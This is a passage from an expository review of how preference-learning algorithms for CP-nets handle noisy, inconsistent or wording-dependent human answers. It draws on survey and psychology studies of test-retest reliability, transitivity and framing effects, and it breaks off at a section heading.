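Repeating the same query is better when errors are independent, because the true answer is the same for every vote. Asking about neighbouring contexts is safer if the robot can't rule out persistent errors, and it gives a person less reason to repeat an earlier answer from memory. Experiments could show which kind of error is more realistic by measuring how often people change their answers when they see the same pair again.

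### Learning from many unreliable answers

Alanazi and colleagues aim for exact identification but acknowledge that practical applications might be better served by a model of random noise and an approximate result. Methods of that kind look for the CP-net that best fits the answers as a whole, so no single answer determines the result.

*Learning Tree-Structured CP-nets with Local Search* (Allen, Siler and Goldsmith, 2017) describes a program that learns a tree-shaped CP-net from a fixed collection of past choices. The program scores each recorded comparison 1 if a candidate CP-net implies it, −1 if the candidate implies the opposite, and 0 if the candidate leaves the pair unordered, then averages these scores. With 100 comparisons, one wrong answer lowers the right CP-net's score by at most 0.02, whereas in a binary search it could have permanently ruled out the right parent.

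The program begins with a random tree, scores every tree that differs from it in one table or one arrow, and moves to the best. Sometimes it moves to a random neighbour instead, so that it doesn't get stuck at a tree that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. It repeats the search from ten starting points and keeps the best tree found.

Allen and colleagues tested the program on comparisons generated from random CP-nets with 10, 15 or 20 attributes. They reversed each comparison with a probability of 4%, 8% or 16%, and sometimes added a comparison between outcomes that the CP-net left unordered. They ran ten trials of 100 comparisons each for every combination of size and noise level. In every set of trials, the learned CP-nets implied, on average, at least 75% as many of the comparisons as the originals did. The learned CP-nets were also usually consistent with more of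 the comparisons than the originals were.

The second result is less impressive than it sounds. The original CP-nets correctly contradict the reversed comparisons, so a learned CP-net that contradicts fewer comparisons has either fit the errors or left more pairs unordered. The program was also scored on the same comparisons it had learned from, so the test doesn't show how well it would predict a new answer.

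Other learners build the CP-net from answers about swaps as the answers arrive. *Online learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from noisy data* (Labernia, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2017) uses measures from information theory to find parents. For example, suppose Peter, who wants his shirt to match his pants, answers 100 questions about shirts, half with black pants and half with white, and gets 20% wrong. He will choose the black shirt about 40 times out of 50 with black pants and 10 times out of 50 with white pants. If the robot sorts the answers by hat instead, he chooses black about half the time in both groups. Knowing his pants reduces the uncertainty about his answer from 1 bit to about 0.72, while knowing his hat doesn't reduce it, so the robot can identify the pants as the parent despite the wrong answers.

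The learner also has to decide when it has enough answers. Labernia and colleagues use the Hoeffding bound, which limits how far an observed average is likely to stray from the true one. According to the bound, if Peter had no tendency either way, there would be less than a 5% chance that he would choose the black shirt in at least 80% of 17 independent answers. If he chose it only 60% of the time, the learner would need 150 answers to reach the same confidence, so noisy answers require the most questions when the preference is slight.

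Labernia and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first to learn CP-nets online from noisy data, and they tested it on synthetic and real data. Alanazi and colleagues explain that the target is a CP-net for a whole group of users, and a user whose taste differs from the group's counts as noise even without making a mistake. The algorithm in *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* (Labernia, Yger and colleagues, 2018) questions several users who may contradict each other, and settles an attribute's rules only once it has found enough swaps to support them. A similar algorithm in *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from noisy data* also allows for incoherence in a single user's preferences.

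These methods no longer guarantee finding exactly the right CP-net. They guarantee a result that is probably close to it, but only under assumptions about the noise. If a user always misreads the same kind of question, collecting more of her answers increases the learner's confidence in the error.

*Noise-Tolerant Active Preference Learning for Multicriteria Choice Problems* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2024) also gives a method with a proven tolerance to noisy answers, but for preference models that combine weighted scores on several criteria. Like Freund and colleagues' program, the method concentrates on questions for which the remaining candidates predict different answers.

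### Recording how often an answer varies

A majority vote discards the minority answers. But if Susan chooses the red shirt on eight evenings out of ten, her choices on the other two may not be mistakes. Bigot and colleagues record this variation in a probabilistic CP-net, which has the same graph as an ordinary CP-net but attaches a probability to each row of each table. In their example, someone most often wants parmesan with pasta bolognese at dinner, and this preference becomes a rule with probability 0.9.

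A probabilistic CP-net describes many ordinary CP-nets. To draw one of them, a program picks a direction for each row independently, using the stated probability. The probability of a particular CP-net is the product of the probabilities of its rows, and the probability that one outcome dominates another is the sum of the probabilities of all the CP-nets in which it does.

For a swap, this total is the probability in the relevant row, so repeated answers give a direct estimate of a table entry, provided the answers vary independently. The calculation takes more work when the outcomes differ in several ways. Suppose Susan prefers a black jacket to a white one with probability 0.9, and a red shirt to a white one with probability 0.8 if the jacket is black and 0.3 if it is white. How likely is it that a black jacket with a red shirt dominates a white jacket with a white shirt?

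An improving sequence has to change both items, in either order. This requires the rule for black jackets to hold, and the rule for red shirts to hold with at least one of the two jackets. The probability that such a sequence exists is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.7) = 77.4%. The same reasoning gives 7.6% for the opposite direction, and in the remaining 15% of cases the CP-net leaves the two outfits unordered. With more attributes, the calculation can become slow. Bigot and colleagues show that, for trees, the difficulty depends mainly on how many attributes differ between the two outcomes, but that for slightly more general graphs the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem.

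The same kind of model can summarise many customers, with each probability giving the share who have that preference. The shares it gives for swaps are then exactly right, but those for combinations may be wrong because it treats the rows as independent. If half the customers prefer black jackets and red shirts and the other half prefer white jackets and white shirts, the model implies that a quarter prefer black jackets and white shirts, although none do.

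For a single person, Bigot and colleagues allow the variation to come from either the questioning or the preferences. A probability of 0.8 is consistent with both. Susan might always prefer red and press the wrong button one time in five, or she might prefer white whenever it rains. In the second case, the weather is a parent of the shirt, and the robot could predict her choice every time if it knew to include the weather.

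## How consistently do people answer paired comparisons?

The learning algorithms assume that Susan would give the same answer if the robot asked again, that her preferences are transitive, and that some CP-net describes them. Economists and psychologists have tested the first two assumptions on people for decades, but almost nobody has tested the third.

### Asking the same question again

Researchers usually test repeatability by giving the same people the same choices some time later. Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, did this with a survey about wind farms in central Germany and also summarised three earlier studies of choices about health and social care.

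| Choices about | Time between surveys | Options per question | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for knee injuries (British students) | two weeks | 2 | 86% |
| Social services (British people aged 60 and over) | 11 to 60 days | 2 | 82% |
| Arthritis drugs (Danish patients) | four months | 2 | 76% in the second interview, 87% in the third |
| Wind farms (central Germany) | eleven months | 3 | 59% |

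The wind farm survey's figure is lower partly because it offered three options. Someone who picks at random repeats an answer half the time with two options, but only a third of the time with three. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the survey scores about 0.4 and the first two studies about 0.65. Some people may also have changed their minds over the eleven months.

Even 86% agreement is low for an algorithm that needs every answer to be right. Only 22% of the students gave the same answer to all 12 repeated questions. If every answer has the same independent chance e of being wrong, two answers to a question agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 86% agreement means an error rate of about 7.6%. At that rate, the robot would have about a one-in-three chance of getting correct answers to all 14 questions it needed to ask for Peter's CP-net.

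But the same 86% would result if people always repeated their answer to 72% of the questions and tossed a coin for the other 28%. In that case, asking again and taking the majority would not help, because those questions have no right answer. A retest also can't detect a mistake that someone makes both times, so these studies don't measure how common such mistakes are.

More recent work shows that the changes are concentrated in certain questions. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight attributes, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 pairs each. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the attributes shuffled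 so that people would not recognise the repeats.

On average, people departed from their own more common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The 20% is closer to chance than it sounds, because in six tosses of a coin, the less common side comes up only 34% of the time on average, rather than 50%.

People were most consistent on pairs that differed on all eight attributes, where seven of the eight favoured the same patient. They were less consistent on pairs that differed on only four attributes, where two favoured each patient. Conflict between the attributes therefore seems to affect consistency more than the number of differences does. Swaps involve no conflict of this kind, so people may answer them consistently, but none of the six repeated pairs was a swap.

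Haste explains little of the inconsistency. In the kidney study, slower answers tended to be less consistent, presumably because people took longer over pairs they found hard. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes two smaller studies of the same kind. In the first, excluding answers that took less than six seconds raised average consistency only from 96.1% to 97.8%.

Consistency is much lower in some studies. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people repeated a choice between options they had found almost equally good, and 70.8% of the answers stayed the same. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, respondents could choose one of two services or refuse both, and 57.9% of answers agreed when the question was repeated. Few respondents refused both, so random answers would have agreed about 45% of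 the time.

### Do people change their answers on purpose?

If Susan prefers the red shirt on Monday and the white one on Tuesday, she may have made a mistake or her mood may have changed. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested a third explanation, that people deliberately vary their answers.

In one experiment, 80 students in Los Angeles chose between pairs of lotteries that paid tokens depending on the roll of a four-sided die. In one hard question, the first lottery paid 10 tokens on two faces and 90 on the other two, and the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. Other questions had a clear winner, and in some, one lottery paid at least as much as the other whatever the roll. The students saw each question three times, scattered among the others, without being told that questions would repeat. Later they answered seven of the questions three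 more times in a row, this time knowing that they would be repeated.

| Students who changed their answer at least once | Scattered repeats | Announced repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|
| On any question | 90% | 71% |
| On a given hard question | 39–51% | 33–48% |
| On any question with a clear winner | 3% | 6% |
| On any question with an obviously worse lottery | 6% | 0% |

A change of mood could explain changed answers to the scattered repeats, but is less likely between one question and the next. Mistakes are also an unlikely explanation, since a student who knows the question is the same can give the same answer. For the hard questions, the median response time fell from seven seconds for the first announced repeat to two for the others, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. In a questionnaire afterwards, 41 of 52 students who had changed an answer in the announced part said they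 had done so on purpose, and none called it a mistake. Most of them wanted to spread their risk. One wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try".

Telling people that they will see a question three times may encourage them to vary their answers, which would exaggerate the effect. But in the part where the repetition was unannounced, 29% of the students also paid a token at least once to have the computer toss a coin for them. The effect also appears with larger stakes and in other kinds of choices. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked one lottery question with ten times the stakes, 13 of 26 students changed their answer. So did 34% of 47 students choosing between payments at different dates, and 42% of 57 choosing how to divide money among three people. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that they can't rule out tastes that change from one second to the next.

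In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli repeated the experiment with 49 students and got similar figures, with 84% changing an answer in the scattered part and 65% in the announced part. They also recorded how the mouse moved, because a path that bends towards the other option suggests hesitation. In the announced part, the path straightened after the first answer, as if the students were carrying out a plan, but in the scattered part it bent as much the third time as the first. Adamo and Coricelli take both patterns as signs of deliberate variation, but people who made up their minds afresh each time would also be expected to produce the second. For the hard questions, changing an answer in one part did not predict changing it in the other, which is another reason to doubt that the changes in the two parts have the same cause.

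The reason for a change matters to the robot, because a majority vote corrects mistakes but turns deliberate variation into a preference that Susan does not have. People have little reason to spread risk when choosing shirts, but they also like variety, a motive that Allen and colleagues mention in their paper on tree-shaped CP-nets.

### Do preferences go round in circles?

The best-known evidence against transitivity is an experiment the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. Eight students chose between five gambles, seeing each of the ten pairs 20 times. The larger the prize, the lower the chance of winning it, and neighbouring gambles differed only slightly. Someone who ignores small differences in the odds will choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, but may choose the better odds when comparing the gambles with the smallest and largest prizes, so that their choices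 form a circle. Tversky found such circles when he counted one gamble as preferred to another if the student chose it more than half the time.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show that counting majorities can make transitive preferences look circular. They describe a professor who always meets a student at whichever of three places is nearest to where she is teaching. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Her preferences are transitive each day, but over the week she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

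A better test asks whether the answers could have come from someone who always has a transitive ranking, but not always the same one. If P(A, B) is the proportion of the time that a person chooses A over B, this requires

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

for any three options. The professor just passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time must rank A above B and B above C together at least 80% of the time, and so must choose A over C at least that often. If they do so only 70% of the time, the sum is 1.1 and they fail, even though their majority choices form a perfectly good ranking.

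Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one of these inequalities, but only one student's violation was too large to attribute to chance. Tversky had picked the eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to circular choices. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, using updated versions of Tversky's gambles and two new sets. Of the 54 sets of answers, two showed significant violations, both from the same person. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce two or three.

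This does not prove that everyone's preferences are transitive. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected in a 2011 comment that the test uses only the overall proportion of choices for each pair and assumes that a person's successive answers are independent. Suppose half the time someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the rest of the time has the opposite preferences. Every proportion is then one half, so this person passes the test, although their preferences are never transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but argue that the transitive explanation is simpler.

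Circles were rare in a more ordinary setting, choosing lunch. Scheibehenne, Miesler and Todd (2007), in *Fast and frugal food choices*, asked 50 people in Berlin to choose between 20 lunch dishes from a local food court, in all 190 possible pairs. On average, 1.7% of the sets of three dishes formed a circle, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce, and no one's rate exceeded 5.8%. Most circles involved dishes that the person liked about equally.

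The number of circles is a poor measure of the number of mistakes. If a person with a strict ranking of 20 dishes gives one wrong answer, about two dishes next to each other in the ranking, the answers form a different ranking with no circles. A wrong answer about the first and last dishes creates 18 circles. Mistakes between dishes of similar appeal are probably the most common, and they are the hardest to detect by counting circles.

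Susan is more likely to answer like the professor than like Tversky's gamblers. If her ranking changes from day to day, her robot can reach a contradiction by combining Monday's answers with Friday's, even if she answered truthfully on both days.

### Do people's choices fit a CP-net?

Allen, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling*, argue that researchers should test preference models on people in controlled experiments instead of relying on records of past choices. According to the abstract, the paper designs such an experiment and discusses the obstacles. The abstract gives no result about whether anyone's preferences fit a CP-net.

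The 2016 tutorial, by three of the same authors, shows an instruction from an experiment of this kind. After making a series of choices, participants had to draw "a map of how you made your decisions" by filling in a diagram and tables, following a sandwich example the experimenters had shown them. The drawing records how people think they chose, but the tutorial doesn't compare it with their choices to check whether they chose that way. It says there were no databases of CP-nets at the time.

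According to Allen and colleagues' paper on tree-shaped CP-nets, psychologists have found that people's reported preferences often conflict with their choices, and that thinking about one's preferences can make one less satisfied with the choice. The paper also cites a survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi and rated them minutes later. In 68% of cases, the ratings implied a different order. Ten items form 45 pairs, and disagreement about a single pair is enough to make the orders differ, so this figure doesn't show that people are inconsistent about most pairs.

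The closest evidence from actual choices concerns simpler models. Scheibehenne and colleagues asked participants how important nine factors, such as price, taste and health, were to them in a lunch, and had them rate every dish on each factor. They compared two rules for predicting the choices. One adds up a dish's ratings after multiplying each by the importance of its factor. The other is lexicographic and uses only the most important factor unless the dishes tie on it.

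The two rules can disagree. Suppose health has an importance of 5 and convenience has an importance of 4. One dish scores 5 for health and 3 for convenience, and another scores 4 for health and 5 for convenience. The first rule multiplies each score by its importance and adds the results, which gives 37 for the first dish and 40 for the second, so it picks the second dish. The other rule picks the first dish because it is healthier.

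Adding up predicted 73% of the 9,500 choices and the short cut predicted 72%, usually from only one factor. So a short cut could explain the choices about as well, but people did not necessarily use one. The two rules mostly picked the same dish because the factors tended to go together. For example, dishes that people considered healthy were usually ones they also considered natural. The rules differed on about 2,200 choices, and adding up predicted 54% of those correctly. Decision times did not show which rule people used either, since people were no faster when only the short cut predicted their choice than when only adding up did.

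A swap changes only one attribute, so both rules pick the outcome with the better value. This kind of shortcut therefore has little effect on the answers to the robot's questions. But the robot also can't detect the shortcut from those answers, which matters once Susan faces a trade-off.

Neither rule includes conditional preferences, such as Susan's choice of shirt, which depends on her jacket and pants. Even when the two rules agreed on a dish, people chose the other one about a fifth of the time. Some of those choices may depend on similar combinations of factors, and others may be mistakes. The experiment can't separate them because nobody saw the same pair twice.

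Newer evidence suggests that people may not know which attributes drive their choices. In *What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026), 471 people made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, then ranked the attributes. The attribute they ranked first matched the one their choices pointed to for only 12.9% of people, against about 11% by chance. The choices of 53.8% showed no systematic strategy.

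This is an undergraduate thesis, and 27 choices are not many for working out which of nine attributes matters most to someone. If the estimate from the choices is often wrong, it will rarely match what people say, however well they know themselves. In Berlin, by contrast, the importance people gave to each factor predicted nearly three quarters of their choices. That could happen even if they misjudged their own priorities, because when good qualities tend to occur together, even the wrong factor predicts choices fairly well.

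### Are there stable preferences to find?

So far, "error" has meant a departure from a preference that Susan already has. Some psychologists doubt that people usually have such preferences before someone asks. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments with pairs of bets, one offering a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a larger one. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. If both answers came from a single internal ranking, they should agree. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, using a method that depends on the question.

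The opposing view, common in economics, is that people have stable preferences and their answers measure those preferences with some error. The marketing article *The Synthesis of Preference* describes this as something like a "master list of utilities". It proposes that researchers study both constructed and inherent preferences and explain how they fit together.

A robot should question Susan differently under the two views. If her answers are noisy readings of her preferences, every answer is useful, old ones are as good as new ones, and enough of them will reveal what she prefers. If she constructs her preferences, a robot that keeps asking the same kind of question will mostly learn how she answers that kind of question. It should then ask in circumstances close to those in which she will choose, for example by showing her two outfits before a ceremony, and allow for the possibility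 that its questions are shaping her taste.

The kidney study partly tests whether inconsistent answers are only noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, whereas if the answers were only noisy, sessions a week apart should agree as well as sessions a day apart. Some people's later answers depended on fewer attributes, while other people's models seemed to fluctuate at random. For people whose answers and models were both unstable, models trained on their choices made 5–16% more errors than models trained on stable people's choices.

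Something other than noise was therefore changing, though not necessarily people's values. A person who considers fewer attributes by the fifth session may have decided that the others are irrelevant, or may be bored. A learner should adapt to a change of mind but not to boredom, and the choices alone do not show which one occurred.

Other results suggest that people's overall preferences are fairly stable. In *Healthy decisions in the cued-attribute food choice paradigm have high test-retest reliability*, people chose between foods in five sessions over 14 days. How often each person picked the healthier food was very consistent, and about 80% of the variation in this figure came from lasting differences between people. In the wind farm survey, 41% of individual answers changed, but the estimate of how much people would pay differed significantly for only one attribute.

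Averages can be stable even when individual answers are not, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. This helps a survey that estimates what a population would pay, or a program that estimates how much someone cares about health. It helps much less when an algorithm can use a single answer to determine which attribute is the parent of another.

### Questions with an obviously worse option

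Many surveys include a question in which one option is at least as good as the other in every respect and better in at least one. Researchers often call this a dominance test, but it is unrelated to the CP-net computation of the same name. *Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis*, for example, describes a survey with one such question and one repeated question, in addition to those used to estimate preferences. The robot can't build such a question from red and white shirts, because neither color is better for everyone, but it could ask whether Susan prefers a clean shirt to the same shirt with a stain.

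How often people answer inconsistently varies a lot between experiments, even for the same questions. Agranov and Ortoleva included three pairs of lotteries in which one lottery was obviously worse. When the repeats of each pair were scattered, 6% of their students answered at least one pair inconsistently. Adamo and Coricelli used the same three pairs, and 24% of their students did so. When the repeats came in a row, nobody in either experiment answered these pairs inconsistently.

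The students who failed may have read the question carefully but not cared about the answer. In the original experiment, nearly all the failures came from one question, in which the better lottery paid 17 or 18 tokens and the worse one always paid 17. The average difference was half a token, or 2.5 cents, and the students knew that only one of their 61 decisions would count.

People may also choose an option for a reason the survey's designer did not intend. A traveller offered two apparently identical flights at different prices might suspect that the cheaper one has hidden charges. If answers are noisy, some attentive people will also answer wrongly by chance. If everyone picks the better option 95% of the time, about 50 out of 1,000 people will get the question wrong, and removing them will not make the remaining answers more reliable.

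Passing a check is also weak evidence that someone is paying attention. With two options, a person who answers at random passes half the time, so a single check will catch only half of the respondents who are not reading the questions. If one wrong answer counts as failure, five checks would catch all but about 3% of them, but would also fail about 23% of attentive people who make a mistake one time in twenty. It is safer to use these questions to estimate how noisy a person's answers are, and then give noisier answers less weight instead of throwing them away.

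## How do the wording and the permitted answers change what people say?

Susan's robot has to put its question into words, and survey researchers have good evidence that different clear wordings can get different answers. People's answers can depend on which option the comparison starts from, whether they choose one option or reject one, how general the question is, and whether they may decline to choose. The learning algorithms nevertheless assume that any clear wording will get the same answer.

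### Which option the comparison starts from

In the question "Is tennis more exciting than football?", researchers call tennis the subject and football the referent. "Is football more exciting than tennis?" seems to be the same question with the roles reversed. In an experiment described in *Comparative judgements* (1992), 30 German students compared the two sports as television entertainment. Some chose among answers that all described tennis as more or less exciting than football, and the others chose among answers that all described football as more or less exciting than tennis.

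| Students compared | Tennis more exciting | Football more exciting | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis with football | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| Football with tennis | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Both groups favoured the referent, the option that the other was compared with. When the students compared their former schoolteachers, the subject, the option being compared, gained instead. Of the students who compared the women with the men, 41% found the women more understanding, against 9% of those who compared the men with the women.

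These groups were small (the tennis percentages are consistent with 17 and 13 students), but larger surveys show the effect too. *Asking comparative questions* (Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann, 1995) found that 45% of people blamed traffic more than industry for air pollution when they compared traffic with industry, but only 24% did when they compared industry with traffic. Its four studies covered 118 students and 617 adults. *Die Vergleichsrichtung bestimmt das Ergebnis von Vergleichsurteilen* (Wänke, 1993) describes a survey of 415 Mannheim households in which 32% preferred newspapers' reporting to television's when newspapers were the subject of the comparison and 23% did when television was.

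This is a problem for a program that asks in both directions. Suppose the same people had answered both questions about sport the way these two groups did. At most 35% would have said yes to tennis and at most 15% yes to football, so at least half would have said no to both. The program would conclude that these people had no preference, although nearly everyone stated one in answer to each question. Someone who hears the two questions in a row would probably notice and make the second answer match the first, but then the wording of the first question determines both answers.

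Wänke explains the effect with Amos Tversky's theory of similarity judgements. People start from the features of the subject and check whether the referent has them too, so they partly overlook features that only the referent has. Being the subject should therefore help an option if its distinctive features are good and hurt it if they are bad. Wänke tested this with descriptions of two invented clothes shops, on a scale from 1 to 11 where higher numbers favour shop A. When the shops had mostly good features, A scored 6.2 as the subject and 4.8 as the referent. When the features were mostly bad, A scored 5.5 as the subject and 6.1 as the referent.

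The effect shrinks when people answer carefully. Wänke asked people to compare two felt-tip pens, either at the start of a questionnaire or near the end of one that took about twenty minutes. At the start, pen A scored 7.9 as the subject and 7.3 as the referent, a difference that could easily be chance. Near the end, it scored 6.9 and 5.3. Peter can probably stay attentive for the 14 questions his robot asked, but 92 questions take about a quarter of an hour. Wänke found the effect even when people could see all the features while comparing, so showing the options side by side doesn't help much.

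At least one reported effect of this kind has not been reproduced. In 1989, Schwarz and Scheuring reported that people who compared their ideal partner with their real one were less satisfied with the relationship than people who compared the real partner with the ideal. Schnell tried to reproduce this in *Die Vergleichsrichtung bestimmt nicht das Ergebnis von Vergleichsprozessen*, in two studies with the original questions and with other material, but the results looked like chance.

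None of these experiments used swaps, such as a choice between two outfits that differ only in the shirt. Susan has few distinctive features to overlook in such a pair, so the effect is probably smaller. It could still occur, because the shirt she starts from may remind her of its own qualities, such as how cheerful red is or how sober white is.

One remedy is to ask half the questions in each direction and average the answers. Wänke objects that the average may not match anyone's view. It would make tennis and football equally exciting, which almost none of the students thought. Wänke advises choosing the direction that fits the decision. A company that may replace a product needs to know how the new one compares with the old one, because customers will never make the reverse comparison once the old one has gone. Similarly, if the robot has laid out a white shirt and might replace it with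 a red one, it should ask how the red shirt compares with the white one.

The direction of a comparison is also different from its word order. "Compared with football, is tennis more exciting?" puts football first but still makes tennis the subject. Wänke (1996), in *Comparative judgments as a function of the direction of comparison*, separated the two and found that direction changed people's answers, while word order had no systematic effect. That result is about sentences, not screen positions, so it is still worth varying which outfit appears on the left, if only to catch someone who always taps the same side.

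### Yes or no, or "which do you prefer?"

Some people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated it in American surveys with a question about crime. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. In another group, about 57% agreed with the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. If the two groups were alike, at least 17% of people would have agreed with both statements.

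Acquiescence always favours the subject of the comparison, so it can't explain the answers about tennis and football, where the subject did worse. Those students also couldn't answer "yes", because they chose from a scale that ran from "much more exciting" to "much less exciting".

A habit of saying yes can be worse for a learning algorithm than carelessness. If Peter says yes to everything, the tree algorithm never finds a conflict pair, so it never looks for a parent. Asking the reverse of any question would reveal the habit, because he would say yes to that too.

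The question "Which do you prefer?" doesn't give people a statement to agree with. But Wänke points out that people then choose for themselves which option to start the comparison from. They are likely to start from the one they know better or have just been thinking about, and the questioner can't tell which option that was. For example, a customer who already owns a Fender may start every comparison from the Fender.

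### Choosing one or rejecting one

The robot could also hold up two outfits and ask which one to put back. With two options, rejecting one means choosing the other, but the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported in 1993 that people treat the two tasks differently. In one problem, people imagined serving on a jury that had to give one parent sole custody of a child. Parent A was average or moderate in every respect. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health problems and a lot of work-related travel. When Shafir asked which parent should get custody, 64% named B. When he asked other people which parent should be denied custody, 55% named B.

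If rejecting were simply the opposite of choosing, the two percentages would add up to 100, but they add up to 119. Shafir proposed that people look for good points when they choose and bad points when they reject, and Parent B has more of both.

In *Accentuation and compatibility* (2021), Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues gave all eight of Shafir's problems to 1,026 people online. For each problem, the table gives the percentage who chose the option with more good and bad points plus the percentage who rejected it.

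| Problem | Shafir, 1993 | Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | 119 | 102 |
| Holiday | 115 | 96 |
| Course | 110 | 95 |
| First pair of lotteries | 125 | 113 |
| Second pair of lotteries | 117 | 119 |
| Ice cream | 117 | 103 |
| Election | 113 | 80 |
| Three lotteries | 117 | 90 |

The effect survived in two problems, reversed in two and was absent in four, and the overall average was almost exactly zero.

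Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that the descriptions had become dated. They had people rate each parental attribute from −5 to 5, and Parent A, who was supposed to be neutral, was rather attractive, with 2.4 for "reasonable rapport with the child" and 2.0 for "average working hours". They then rewrote the problem so that one parent was neutral again. When asked about the other parent, 71% awarded custody and 57% denied it, a total of 128. A second version, closer to the original wording, gave a total of 119.

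Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, prefers an explanation based on noise. If rejecting is the harder task, people's answers will be noisier when they reject, and so closer to an even split. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and choose it, but noise lowers A's support to 60% when they reject. Then 40% reject A, and the percentages choosing and rejecting A add up to 110, even though nobody weighed good and bad points differently in the two tasks. The same reasoning explains the election problem, where only 9% chose the candidate with more good and bad points. Noise raised that candidate's support to 29% among the people who rejected, so the total fell below 100.

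Noise may explain most of the older results, but it doesn't explain the result of Shafir and Cheek's first new version. In that version, 71% of the people who chose favoured the second parent, compared with 43% of those who rejected. Noise can pull a majority towards half but not below it, and with 280 people in the group that rejected, a result that far below half would be unlikely by chance.

In a swap, neither outfit has many more good and bad points than the other, so Shafir's effect can have little influence on Susan's answer. Her answer can still be noisy, which is a reason to ask her what she would rather wear instead of what to put back. It is also a reason to be somewhat cautious about her corrections. When she takes off the white shirt and puts on a red one, she starts by rejecting the white one, and she might have chosen differently if the robot had shown her both shirts.

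### "In general" or with everything else fixed?

Guerin and colleagues' program begins with questions such as "In general, do you prefer a guitar that is red or gold?" The customer in their example says gold. She prefers gold for heavy guitars and light Gibsons but red for light Fenders, so she would have said red if the program had asked her to choose between a red and a gold light Fender. Both answers are truthful. The general question relies on her being able to think through the possible guitars and report what she prefers most of the time, and her answer to it is right for three of the four combinations of weight and brand.

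A general statement can also mean several things. *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics* (Da Silva Neves and Kaci, 2009) tested four readings that researchers have proposed, using menus of a main course, a wine and a dessert, with two options for each.

| Reading | What "I prefer fish to meat" means |
|---|---|
| Other things equal | Each fish menu beats the meat menu with the same wine and dessert |
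| Strong | Every fish menu beats every meat menu |
| Optimistic | At least one fish menu beats every meat menu |
| Pessimistic | At least one meat menu is worse than every fish menu |

Someone who eats fish but avoids meat on principle probably means "I prefer fish" in the strong sense, since they would choose fish even with the wrong wine. Someone else may like fish with white wine best but prefer meat to fish when the wine is red. For this person, "I prefer fish" is true under the optimistic reading but not under the "other things equal" reading.

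Thirty first-year psychology students in Toulouse imagined composing a meal in a restaurant. They ranked the eight menus, then judged all 28 pairs of menus and three pairs of single values, such as meat and fish. Da Silva Neves and Kaci derived three to seven general statements from each student's answers. They used these statements to rank the menus under each reading and compared the result with the student's own ranking. In the table, a reading fails if the student's statements contradict each other under it, and smaller distances mean a better fit.

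| Reading | Failed for | Distance for the favourite menu | Average distance for all ranked menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other things equal | 36.6% | 1.50 | 2.44 |
| Strong | 10% | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 0.62 | 2.54 |
| Optimistic | 0% | 0.55 | 2.53 |

Da Silva Neves and Kaci conclude that the optimistic and pessimistic readings are psychologically more plausible than the other two. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, but if the conclusion is right, it would be a problem for CP-nets, whose rules all rely on "other things equal".

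The last column points slightly the other way, although it covers only 19 students. The optimistic reading is also much easier to satisfy. If every fish menu beats its meat counterpart, then the fish counterpart of the best meat menu beats all the meat menus, so the optimistic reading holds whenever "other things equal" does. It also produces more ties. In an example that da Silva Neves and Kaci work through, "other things equal" sorts the eight menus into five levels, while the optimistic reading sorts them into only three, so a student's favourite can't be far from the top.

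The strong reading failed for 10% of students, while "other things equal" failed for 36.6%. But the strong reading has all the requirements of "other things equal" and more, so it should fail at least as often on the same statements. The first column must therefore reflect something besides the definitions, perhaps the way the rankings were built.

Finally, da Silva Neves and Kaci discarded every answer of "equally preferred" or "incomparable", so the study provides little evidence about people who often have no preference. The students also never explained what they would mean by a general statement. The results give some reason not to treat "I prefer fish" as a rule for every menu. They give no reason to distrust swaps, such as a choice between fish and meat, each with white wine and cake, because these need no interpretation. Twelve of the 28 pairs of menus were swaps.

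### Letting people decline to choose

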